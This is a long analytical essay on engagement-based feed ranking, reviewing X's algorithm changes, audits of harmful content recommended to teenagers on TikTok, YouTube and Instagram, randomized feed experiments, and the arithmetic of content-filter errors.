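The audit describes Twitter before it became X, and the ranking has changed a lot since. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the formula Twitter published in 2023 already gave a high weight to the predicted chance of negative feedback, such as a user pressing "not interested". X has since removed all the hand-made signals of relevance and now uses a model based on Grok to make the predictions, which learns from each user's past likes, replies and shares.

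In late 2025, Social Media Today reported that X had started ranking the "Following" feed by default, though users could still switch to chronological order. X had also begun opening the app on the "For You" feed, even for people who had last used "Following". Because people now see a ranked feed unless they switch, the time they spend on it is weaker evidence that they prefer it.

Other changes give more weight to deliberate acts. In July 2026, X began to favour replies from people the user follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). In August it published its current weights. Copying a post's link counted forty times as much as liking it, according to a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). Someone who copies a link has probably decided to send it to somebody, which takes more thought than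 a like.

Mick, a user who follows X's code releases, calculated in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* around the start of December 2026 that a predicted "not interested" counted for −55.72 points and a predicted like for 0.708. If those figures are right, a chance of about 1 in 1,600 of a "not interested" cancels the credit a post gets for a 5% chance of a like. Mick also found new labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies no longer count when it ranks such posts, though Mick couldn't confirm that this had taken effect. If it has, X has accepted that a reply doesn't always show that someone valued a post.

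In October 2026, Elon Musk announced that X was working on predicting how long people will view a post and whether they will read it to the end (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time*, 2026). He did not explain how much weight these predictions would carry. Finishing a long article may well show interest, but a feed that is hard to stop scrolling also produces long viewing times.

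So the audit's numbers can't be applied to X today. The published weights don't resolve this either, because they show how much a like counts but not which posts the model expects people to like. Gregor Wiedemann of Leibniz-HBI similarly says that earlier code openly gave Musk's posts special treatment, whereas any bias in the current system would be inside the Grok model, where readers of the code can't see it.

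### Newer evidence on what people want from a feed

Later research has mostly found the same gap. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose the values they wanted their feeds to promote, and a language model labelled how strongly each post expressed them. Ranking posts by those values produced an order uncorrelated with that of the engagement-based feed, which gave the most prominence to individualistic values. The researchers conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values users want to see.

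That conclusion goes a little too far. The lack of correlation shows that engagement isn't an indirect measure of these values, but not that people would be better off with a feed ranked by the values instead. A post can express a value strongly and still be dull, and someone who wants more kindness in a feed also wants posts about things they care about.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) studied young adults who use social media. The participants clearly distinguished between news that draws engagement and news that an ideal feed should put first. They also considered the feed as a whole, such as whether it balanced different views, and traded off trustworthiness against relevance. Neither clicks nor the Twitter audit's yes-or-no question about each tweet can capture such judgements, because both concern one item at a time.

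Better prediction may even widen the gap. Lerman argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, partly because they vary less from person to person. A system that learns from whatever it can predict best will therefore learn most about people's impulses. People also rely more on quick reactions when they have too much to take in, as they do in an endless feed. Lerman does not test this argument with a new experiment, but it fits the Twitter results.

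Lerman also describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people listened to songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs attracted most of the listeners, but which ones did varied widely between identical copies of the site. A song's appeal to people who hadn't seen the ranking was a poor predictor of its success. Listeners mostly tried songs near the top of the list, so their choices reflected the ranking more than their tastes, even though they weren't giving in to temptation.

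### In defence of behaviour

None of this shows that people's answers are generally a better guide than their behaviour. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than platforms collect by tracking what users do. Companies can train a model to predict the missing answers, but with few examples it will predict unusual tastes poorly. Even in the audit, where each person rated about twenty tweets on a three-point scale, many tweets tied and the ties had to be broken at random.

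When asked what they want to read, people also describe the reader they would like to be. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* were partly thinking about what other people should see and what deserves to spread. Those concerns are reasonable, but they differ from what is good for the user. For example, someone who believes everyone should follow local politics but never reads about it gains little from a feed full of council meetings.

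Answering a survey question also takes almost no time, whereas watching a film takes two hours. People may tick any box to finish a survey, so Milli and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks. If users knew that their answers moved posts up and down, some would surely vote against posts by people they dislike, even ones they enjoyed reading.

The deeper objection is that reflection need not outrank enjoyment. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, so in their model an item watched on impulse is worth nothing, however much the user enjoys it. If each of these items instead gave 0.6 units of real enjoyment, the user's net loss per item would be 0.4 rather than 1. With p at 0.8, the session would then be worth 5 − (4 × 0.4), or 3.4, instead of 1 as in the original model. If the enjoyment were worth more than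 the lost time, a more moreish feed would leave the user better off.

So the model's most pessimistic results depend on a view about what counts as a good life, and hedonists would reject that view. People do sometimes feel guilty about perfectly good evenings in front of the television. But this objection supports ranking by engagement only if the enjoyment is real and large enough. In the Twitter audit, the ranked feed raised anger by 0.27 and happiness by only 0.12, so it doesn't seem to provide just harmless enjoyment.

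Some evidence also supports ranking by behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings brought shoppers substantial gains over a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. These gains are in consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it. Economists normally estimate this from what people choose, so the result depends on the assumption that choices reveal what benefits people. That assumption seems reasonable for shopping, because people who have compared prices and paid have usually thought about their choice for longer than people who stop scrolling to watch a video.

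### Telling chips from salad

Some behaviour may be better evidence than other behaviour of what is good for the user. In the model, the impulsive self controls whether a visit continues, but the reflective self decides whether to start one. A platform that counts visitors as well as minutes can therefore learn something about the reflective self's preferences that session lengths don't show.

Suppose half the users have an outside option worth 1 per item, as before, and the other half have one worth 1.2. With v at 1.5, q at 0.9 and p at 0.5, everyone visits and looks at 11 items on average. If p rises to 0.8, a visit is no longer worthwhile for the half with the better option, so they stay away, while the others look at 14 items on average. A company that measured only its active users would see the average session grow by more than a quarter, even though viewing across all users had fallen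 from 11 items per person to 7.

Real figures are harder to interpret. Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that X pointed to signs of improvement while outside measures showed its use declining. One would expect this pattern from moreish content, but people had many other reasons to leave X.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check what behaviour means, instead of ranking by survey answers directly. If changes that lengthen sessions also raise satisfaction, the platform can rely on its behavioural data. If satisfaction falls, it should rely on that data less. The comparison has to be between versions of the service, not between long and short sessions on the same version. With p at 0.8 in the original example, a session of 30 items is worth about 4.4 to the user on average, and one of 10 items is worth slightly less than zero. This is because very long sessions mostly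 come from people who wanted a lot that day. If a company noticed this pattern and made its feed harder to leave so that everyone had long sessions, its users would be worse off.

Surveys can also measure how much time people wish they had spent. In the example with p at 0.8, users wanted 10 items and looked at 14, so their answers would reveal the 4 unwanted ones. But minimizing regret is a poor objective, because an app that nobody opens causes none, and in the case where moreish content was also more valuable, the best feed for the user still included about two unwanted items per session.

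Platforms can also learn from how users respond to design changes. A reminder to take a break hardly affects someone who wants to continue, but it gives someone who has only been scrolling on impulse a chance to leave. If many users leave at the reminder, the content is probably moreish. Automatic play works in reverse. If turning it on greatly increases the viewing of celebrity gossip but hardly affects science videos, the platform has reason to give a minute of gossip less weight. These tests still rely on a good guess about how the change affects people, and such guesses can be wrong, as with the sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing.

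Deliberate behaviour is the best guide to what is good for users when they control whether they use the service. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users foresee how a visit will go and stay away if it isn't worth it. They acknowledge that their model leaves out habits, which research on digital addiction suggests may be a major cause of overuse. Someone who opens an app forty times a day out of habit will appear very satisfied by almost any count of visits, and asking them may be the only way to find out that they aren't.

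## Does ranking by predicted behaviour expose users to harm?

Critics of ranking by predicted behaviour usually argue that it draws people, especially teenagers, into material that injures them. This is more serious than the complaint that clicks are a poor guide to what is good for people, which could be true even if users only lost half an hour to dull videos.

The argument that ranking by predicted behaviour exposes users to harm combines three claims. The first is that ranking shows people more harmful content than they would otherwise see, which researchers call amplification. The second is that people already at risk, such as a teenager unhappy with her body, see the most of it. The third is that seeing it leaves them worse off. Any of these could be true without the others. A ranking could double everyone's exposure to violent clips that upset nobody, or it could reduce average exposure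 while concentrating what remains on a few vulnerable people.

The claims also need different evidence. To show amplification, researchers have to compare the ranked feed with another feed. To show that people at risk get more harmful content, they have to know who those people are and what the service showed them. To show that the content makes them worse off, researchers have to follow real people and estimate how they would have fared without it, ideally by changing the feeds of a randomly chosen group.

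### Compared with what?

Amplification is a ratio:

Amplification = share of harmful items in the ranked feed / share in the baseline feed

Suppose 12% of the videos recommended to the teenager in the earlier example are about extreme dieting. The table gives invented figures for four possible baselines.

| Baseline | Dieting videos | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Newest videos from accounts she follows | 15% | 0.8 |
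| Videos she has watched before | 6% | 2 |
| Feed of a brand-new account | 2% | 6 |
| Random sample of all uploads | 1% | 12 |

The same feed can cut a user's exposure to harmful content by a fifth or multiply it by twelve, depending on the baseline. A random sample is a harsh baseline, because any feed that suits someone's tastes will differ from it. The accounts the user follows may be too lenient a baseline, since the service may have suggested them. The right baseline depends on the decision being made. Someone who wants to replace ranking with date order should compare the feed with date order, as Milli and colleagues did on Twitter.

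Even a comparison of two feeds on one account can understate amplification if browsing one feed changes the other, because the feeds then grow more alike. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) assumes that this doesn't happen, so the researchers checked whether their estimates shrank as accounts built up a history. The estimates for political and toxic content did not change significantly. The estimate for left-leaning content went from 21.7% below the baseline on the first day to 6.2% below it after a week, when it no longer differed significantly from the baseline.

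### Test accounts on TikTok

Much of the public evidence about teenagers' feeds comes from test accounts, which researchers register under a false age and run by hand or with software. In one of the larger early tests, described in *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), Amnesty International and its technical partners set up 40 automated TikTok accounts for supposed 13-year-olds in the United States and Kenya, and analysed the 31 that lasted to the end. Each ran for about an hour a day for ten days. Some accounts rewatched videos tagged with terms linked to mental health, such as "sadtiktok", and skipped everything else. Others rewatched videos on general interests such as animals and travel, or videos of both kinds.

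In the feeds of the American accounts interested only in mental health, such videos reached 40% to 55% between the fifth and eighth days, but they stayed below 10% for accounts with wider interests. Reviewers also judged 540 videos from the mental-health accounts, and classed as potentially harmful 17% of those from the first day and 44% of those from the tenth.

"Potentially harmful" was a broad label. Of the 147 videos that received it, 68 showed people talking about their own anxiety, depression or self-harm without romanticising it. Twenty glamorised or trivialised these problems, described plans for self-harm or suicide, or encouraged them. Amnesty International counted the milder videos because a feed full of them might hurt a depressed child even if a single one would not. That is plausible, but a test account can't measure how videos affect a child.

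The results also depended heavily on how the accounts behaved. Those that rewatched both mental-health and general videos saw at most 1.4% mental-health content. The feeds did not always become more extreme, either. Halfway through, one group switched to rewatching only videos with the most depressive tags, and mental-health content in its American feeds then fell, probably because few such videos appeared for the accounts to rewatch. The measure was partly circular, since the same tags determined which videos the accounts rewatched and which ones the researchers counted. Amnesty International acknowledged this problem and said it had too few accounts for statistical tests.

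Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) compared what accounts located in France had watched on TikTok with what TikTok then recommended to them. Researchers copied the viewing history of a hand-run account onto automated ones, then collected about 200 recommendations for each without giving TikTok any further signals. When sad or depressive videos made up 4.9% of the copied history, they made up almost 13% of the recommendations, and when they made up 7.6%, the share rose to 16%. The effect was weaker for videos about self-harm and suicide, although watching more of them still led TikTok to recommend more of them.

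These figures suggest that TikTok more than doubled the share of sad videos, but the 4.9% baseline understates the account's interest in them. The researcher who created the viewing history watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped the rest. Sad videos were therefore a small share of what the account had been shown but a large share of what the researcher had shown any interest in. Even a system that only matched those interests would have recommended more than 4.9%.

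The hand-run accounts produced more alarming results. Sad videos appeared within five minutes, before the accounts had signalled any preference, and all three accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts in less than three hours. TikTok replied that the method had predetermined the outcome, according to Particle.news' *Amnesty France Files DSA Complaint Accusing TikTok of Steering Teens Into Self‑Harm*. The company has a point, since the test doesn't show how many teenagers rewatch every sad video and skip all others. But a depressed teenager may do something similar for an evening, so it matters how the feed responds to that behaviour.

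In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) ran 30 new American accounts for a week in January 2026, varying the accounts' behaviour to measure its effect. Half began by searching for expressions of distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and half by searching for help. A language model identified videos about mental health. Some accounts watched these for 25 seconds longer than the rest, some skipped them, and some watched everything for six to eight seconds.

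Mental-health videos made up about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on them, 16% to 20% for those that treated all videos alike and 11% to 13% for those that skipped them. The initial search made little difference to these shares. Among accounts that lingered, those that had searched for help saw more supportive than harmful videos, though they continued to receive some harmful ones. Those whose search had expressed distress saw more harmful than supportive videos.

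This is good evidence that the feed responded more to what the account watched than to what it had asked for, as one would expect from a system that ranks by predicted behaviour. It doesn't show how much the first search added, because every account made one. The model's labels were also rough. When one person checked 100 videos, the model scored 64.5% at spotting harmful ones, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

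*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) compared feeds before and after searches, using accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages from 13 to 40. Of the videos returned by searches for harmful terms, 35% to 56% were harmful, but the share of harmful videos in the feed returned to its earlier level once the accounts resumed scrolling. Searching for harmful videos without lingering on them therefore seems to have little lasting effect on the feed.

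In a separate test in which accounts only scrolled, a language model labelled between 22.5% and 48.6% of the videos harmful, depending on the country and age. These figures may overstate the harm. The model applied 13 categories based on TikTok's own rules, and the largest was sexually suggestive content, not self-harm. Its labels agreed only modestly with those of native speakers, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The accounts also paused for no more than a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok little information about their preferences. The test therefore measured what TikTok shows accounts with almost no record of preferences, and can't show how much harmful content ranking by predicted behaviour adds.

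Audits have produced different results on whether younger users get better protection. In the scrolling test, accounts for 13-year-olds were shown fewer harmful videos than accounts for 19-year-olds in Italy and Sweden, but about as many in France. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) reported minimal differences between youth and adult accounts in preliminary results. According to Saffari and Pierri's summary, *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Gajula and colleagues, 2025) found that accounts for 13-year-olds encountered harmful content more often than accounts for 18-year-olds on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram.

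### People already at risk

Researchers need to study real users to find out whether vulnerable people see more harmful content, because test accounts have no feelings to report. Instagram's owner, Meta, did such a study, which Reuters revealed in *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). According to the full version of the story, printed in Deccan Chronicle, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled what those teenagers saw over three months.

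Researchers looked for posts that prominently showed certain body parts, contained judgements about body types or concerned disordered eating. These posts made up 10.5% of what was seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad, compared with 3.3% for the others. A wider group of sensitive posts, including risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering, made up 27% of what the first group saw and 13.6% of what the others saw.

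This is strong evidence that the teenagers who felt worst saw the most of this material, but it doesn't show why. The posts may have made them unhappy, or unhappy teenagers may have looked for the posts, as Meta's researchers acknowledged. An interest in fashion or fitness could also lead teenagers both to feel worse and to see more of these posts. The threefold gap could therefore exist even if the posts had no effect on anyone's mood.

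The reported figures also don't separate recommended posts from those the teenagers searched for or saw from accounts they followed. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, said that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed and not from search. Even if the unhappiness came first, a feed that responds to it with more body-focused posts may be making it worse. Meta could hardly have filtered these posts at the time. Its existing tools checked for violations of Instagram's rules, which these posts didn't break, and missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study.

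Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who had depression, died from an act of self-harm in November 2017. At her inquest, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that what she saw online had probably harmed her mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He also found that algorithms had sometimes led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which she had not requested. The Independent's *Molly Russell inquest* (2022) prints his remarks in full.

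In her last six months, Molly Russell saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts, and 2,100 of them (13%) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to The Independent's *Molly Russell*, a summary of the evidence. Amnesty International describes the 13% as a share of the posts she viewed, but people see many posts they don't respond to. Campaign Asia reported that police found Instagram's algorithm had recommended 476 accounts to her. Of these, 34 (about 7%) had sad or depressive content, although a single account can supply many posts. Pinterest, an image-sharing service, had emailed her "10 depression pins you might like".

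Witnesses disagreed about how harmful the material was. Leigh Day's *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from the family's solicitors, reports that Meta's head of health and wellbeing considered the vast majority of the posts safe. Navin Venugopal, the court's expert on child psychiatry, said the material would have made Molly feel more hopeless.

The coroner heard from both sides and could examine one girl's history in far more detail than is possible in a survey. Nobody can know for certain what would have happened without those posts, and one case isn't enough to establish how often feeds do such harm. But the case shows that the harm can be extremely severe, which is a reason to take even a small risk seriously.

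### Separating the ranking from the user

Homa Hosseinmardi, who co-wrote *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, reached a much more favourable view of ranking in her research on political videos. In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) followed the browsing of more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019 and found no evidence that YouTube's recommendations were systematically driving people to far-right videos. Viewers often arrived from other websites, and their choices on YouTube resembled their choices elsewhere.

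Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, studied 1,181 Americans in 2020. A small group with strong racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of these channels. They often subscribed to the channels or followed links from outside YouTube, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended. Ranking still matters, because a subscription prompts YouTube to recommend more from the channel, but the study suggests that recommendations mostly served an existing interest.

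Observed viewing can't fully separate the ranking from the user. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, explain the problem by writing a recommendation as:

A(D, τ)

A worrying recommendation may come from the algorithm (A), its training data (D), or the information it has about the user (τ). Someone who watches only dog videos, for example, will get a feed full of dogs, which doesn't mean the algorithm is bad. A counterfactual audit examines what the system would have recommended if one of the three had been different and the others had stayed the same.

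To study the teenager whose feed was 12% dieting videos, an auditor could copy her history onto new accounts, leaving the dieting videos out of one copy. If that copy gets a feed with 2% dieting videos, the dieting videos in her history account for ten percentage points. If the company runs her full history through a version of the ranking that ignores how long she watched each video, and dieting videos fall to 7%, ranking by watching time accounts for five of those ten points. Outsiders can do the first test, but only the company can easily do the second.

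Akpinar and colleagues also discuss "reachability", which measures how far users can change their recommendations by changing their own behaviour. An auditor could adapt this to measure how many dieting videos the teenager would have to skip before the system stopped recommending them. The TikTok accounts that skipped mental-health videos for a week were still getting some at the end.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) compares what users chose to watch with what they would have watched by following YouTube's recommendations. Automated accounts first replayed the histories of real users. Some then kept copying the user's choices, while others followed recommendations according to fixed rules. On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material, and the difference was greatest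 for accounts based on the heaviest partisan viewers. When an account with a heavily partisan history switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos, while the home page changed more slowly.

This is better evidence about what ranking adds than any of the TikTok audits, but it concerns a different harm on a different service. YouTube also changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce borderline content. When Whittaker and colleagues tested YouTube at the beginning of that year, an account became twice as likely to see extreme material after interacting with far-right videos. They found no comparable effect on Reddit. The later YouTube result may therefore partly reflect protective measures, and a service that ranked only by predicted engagement might do worse.

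The 2024 study compared recommendations with what heavy viewers chose for themselves. Recommendations can be milder than those choices and still harm someone. People also make fewer choices on TikTok, where the next video appears automatically, than on YouTube, where many search and subscribe.

### Replacing the ranking

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by randomly assigning real users to different feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) did this with Meta's cooperation in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months around the 2020 US election, they gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order and kept the usual ranking for the others. More than 20,000 people took part on each service.

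People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the services. On Facebook, they saw about half as much uncivil content, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, from a low level. Untrustworthy and political content increased on Instagram too. The chronological feed had no significant effect on how polarised people were or how much they knew about politics.

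Facebook's ranking exposed users to more of one kind of harmful content and less of another than date order did. The reduction may not have come from predicting behaviour, since Facebook's normal ranking also demoted some unreliable sources. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later pointed out that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so its ranked feed probably contained less misinformation than usual. The experiment therefore did not isolate the effect of ranking by predicted behaviour.

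The experiment provides little evidence about harm to teenagers. The participants were adults, the main outcomes were political, and an average over thousands of people could hide serious harm to a few. Its great advantage is that participants were assigned at random, so differences in what the groups saw can't be due to differences in what they liked.

### Does social media harm teenagers' mental health?

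Experts still disagreed in 2026 about whether social media causes poor mental health in adolescents. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. The rise coincided with the spread of smartphones and social media, but that doesn't rule out other causes.

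Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being, or a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and others reply that averaging over all screen use and both sexes hides a stronger link for girls who use social media heavily. Such a link would still not show whether the heavy use or the unhappiness came first.

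Some studies give better evidence of causation. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared American colleges that got access to Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that students' mental health worsened after it arrived. This supports Haidt's general argument but not the case against ranking, because Facebook didn't introduce its News Feed until 2006. Students could evidently feel worse about themselves by comparing their lives with other people's, even when no algorithm chose what they saw.

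Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, randomly assigned people to leave one of the services before the 2020 election. Those who left Facebook for six weeks reported a better emotional state than those who left for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations, and the difference for Instagram was 0.04. These effects are real but small, and because people left the entire service, the study cannot isolate the effect of ranking.

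Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), a commentary by Mike Masnick on US verdicts against Meta and YouTube, argues that social media is not inherently harmful to children. It quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, who thinks a small number of people cannot stop using social media even though it seriously impairs their lives. She would not call the vast majority of users addicted. Masnick uses her view to criticise the verdicts, but she also argues that reserving "addiction" for severe cases strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable.

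A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a minority. Suppose a feed worsens the mental health of 5% of teenagers by half a standard deviation and has no effect on the others. The average effect is then 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.025 standard deviations. A common rule of thumb for the size of an experiment is:

People needed in each group = 16 / (effect in standard deviations)²

An experiment on all teenagers would need about 25,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this effect. If researchers could recruit only the vulnerable 5%, they would need about 64 in each group. They can't identify those teenagers perfectly, but Meta's survey found 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. If a group like this consented, researchers could show a randomly chosen half fewer body-focused posts to test whether the posts were making them feel worse.

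## Does protection work, and what does it cost?

Even if a feed harms some of its users, a filter may not help them. It may miss most of the harmful posts, remove others that people valued, or send users to another app that has no filter. Defenders of accuracy also tend to argue that protection requires large sacrifices. Their opponents say the sacrifices are small, but the two sides often have different sacrifices in mind.

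### What a protection can cost

Protection can reduce predictive accuracy, engagement, revenue, the supply of harmless content or users' satisfaction. It can reduce one of these without reducing another.

A filter may not reduce predictive accuracy at all. In the earlier example, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 lowered the expected precision at 3 of the teenager's feed, but the prediction for each video was just as accurate as before. Suppose a video counted as a success only if she watched it and it left her no worse off. The dieting video would then contribute 0.70 × 0.1, or 0.07, and the filter would raise expected precision from 0.29 to 0.41. Whether accuracy and protection conflict therefore depends partly on what counts as a relevant item. A filter can still make predictions worse over time, because the model gets little data about videos the system never shows.

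Measures of engagement can move in opposite directions. When YouTube adopted watch time as a measure, views immediately fell by 20%. The company accepted the drop because it thought viewers were getting more value from what they watched.

Revenue depends on more than engagement. Stray and colleagues noted in 2022 that ad-funded services often use one recommender for content and another for adverts, each with its own objective. A subscription company mainly needs people to stay for months, which current recommenders are poor at predicting.

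When protection hides harmless content, the people who would have enjoyed it and the people who made it lose out. This loss may not show up in a company's figures, because users who never see a good video usually watch something else. User satisfaction can rise or fall, and a company has to ask users to find out which.

### The arithmetic of filter errors

Harmful items are usually rare, so even a good filter makes most of its removals by mistake. Suppose 1% of 10,000 items are harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It removes 90 of the 100 harmful items and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Of 585 removals, about 85% are mistakes. In general:

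Share of removals that are mistakes = (1 − b) × f / [(1 − b) × f + b × c]

Here b is the share of items that are harmful, c is the share of harmful items the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless items it flags.

The filter may still be worth having, because it cuts the harmful share of the feed from 1% to about 0.1% and keeps 95% of the harmless items. When more of the feed is harmful, a smaller share of the filter's removals are mistakes. In a feed like the one in the previous section, where 12% of the videos were about extreme dieting, only 29% of the same classifier's removals would be mistakes. That is a reason to filter more strictly for people at risk. But the harmless videos in such a feed may include many about food, exercise and recovery, which are harder to tell from the harmful ones. If the classifier flagged 20% of the harmless videos, 62% of its removals would be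 mistakes.

If a designer raises the score at which the filter acts, it catches fewer harmless items by mistake but lets more harmful ones through. The table gives invented figures for four settings, again with 100 harmful items in 10,000.

| Setting | Harmful items removed | Harmless items removed | Removals that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious | 30 | 10 | 25% |
| Cautious | 60 | 99 | 62% |
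| Middle | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| Strict | 98 | 1,485 | 94% |

The settings are best compared one step at a time. Going from cautious to middle removes 30 more harmful items and 396 more harmless ones, or about 13 harmless items for each harmful one. Going from middle to strict removes about 124 harmless items for each harmful one. Losing 13 harmless items may be justified to keep a video that encourages suicide away from a depressed teenager, but it is hard to think of a merely unpleasant video whose removal would justify losing 124 harmless ones.

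Wrongly demoting a harmless item does less damage than removing it, but demotion doesn't by itself improve the ratio of views lost by harmless items to views lost by harmful ones. If the middle setting cut the views of every flagged item by 80% instead of removing it, harmless items would lose the equivalent of 396 items' views and harmful ones 72, which is still 5.5 to 1. The ratio improves if the penalty grows with the classifier's confidence. If the system removed everything the cautious setting would catch and halved the views of whatever only the middle setting would catch, harmless items would lose the equivalent of 297 items' views and harmful ones 75, or about 4 to 1, but this would leave more harmful material in view than removing everything caught at the middle setting.

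### What filters suppress by mistake

Filters' mistakes are systematic. Many researchers and companies use Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates what share of people would call a comment toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) describe a large trial of alternative feeds, two of which relied on Perspective. They had planned to demote posts that Perspective's detectors flagged for profanity, sexual explicitness or flirtation, but dropped all three detectors because they wrongly flagged too many constructive posts. They also dropped a detector meant to find nuance, which mostly measured comment length.

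Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran Perspective on tweets by well-known American drag queens. It rated a significant number of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it treated words that friends use jokingly with each other as insults. YouTube had a similar problem in 2017, when its optional Restricted Mode hid many harmless videos by gay and transgender creators. The company apologised, and says it also began checking in 2017 whether its recommendations are fair to groups such as LGBTQ+ people.

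Videos about recovery are at similar risk because they use the same words, and often the same images, as harmful ones. Many of the TikTok videos that Amnesty International's reviewers labelled potentially harmful only showed people talking about their own struggles. A filter trained on those labels would learn to hide such videos from everyone, including teenagers who might find them comforting. The people a filter is meant to protect may therefore lose the most from its mistakes. None of these cases shows how often a large service makes such mistakes. Measuring that would require checking a random sample of what the service suppresses.

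### Early tests at YouTube and Facebook

Companies have tested protections on their own users for years, though outsiders usually learn only what the company discloses or someone leaks. In 2015 YouTube began to demote sensational tabloid-style videos. YouTube says watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with setting no limits. If so, ranking by predicted engagement had not been maximising engagement, perhaps because such videos attract clicks but put people off the service.

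In 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting fake cures for serious illnesses. A classifier trained on human reviewers' ratings identified these videos. The change affected less than 1% of videos, and all of them stayed available. YouTube reported that Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

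This is evidence that demotion can greatly reduce how much borderline material people watch through recommendations. It doesn't show that they watched 70% less of it overall, because they could still reach it through subscriptions, searches and links. YouTube also didn't report whether anyone was better off.

Facebook found a clearer conflict between protecting users and keeping them on the site. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports that the company asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that widely seen posts were more likely to be rated bad. Engineers trained a model to predict these ratings and demoted the posts it predicted users would rate bad. Users saw fewer objectionable posts but opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook adopted this version,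 which left more bad posts in feeds but did not reduce visits or time spent.

The second version may have been a sensible compromise, since a weaker penalty also does less damage when the model is wrong. But in a summary seen by Roose and colleagues, the team said it tried something else because visits had fallen. A Facebook spokesman said the company never changed its feed solely because of the effect on time spent. The survey question was also about the world, not the reader, so neither test shows whether the change was good for the people who used the feed.

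### Hiding toxic posts

Researchers can now run such tests without a company's help by using browser extensions that alter a page before the user sees it. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter and YouTube on a computer. After two weeks of observation, they used an extension to hide toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group for six weeks, without telling them. The extension hid anything that at least three in ten people would call toxic, according to a classifier similar to Perspective. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen and cut the average toxicity of the rest of their feeds by 73% compared with the control group.

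Participants used the services less. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a 9% drop, and saw 27% fewer adverts there and 6% fewer on Twitter. Using typical advertising prices, the researchers estimated that the two companies lost about $440 in total over the trial. Participants' own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so filtering a whole service might reduce the supply of toxic material as well as the demand.

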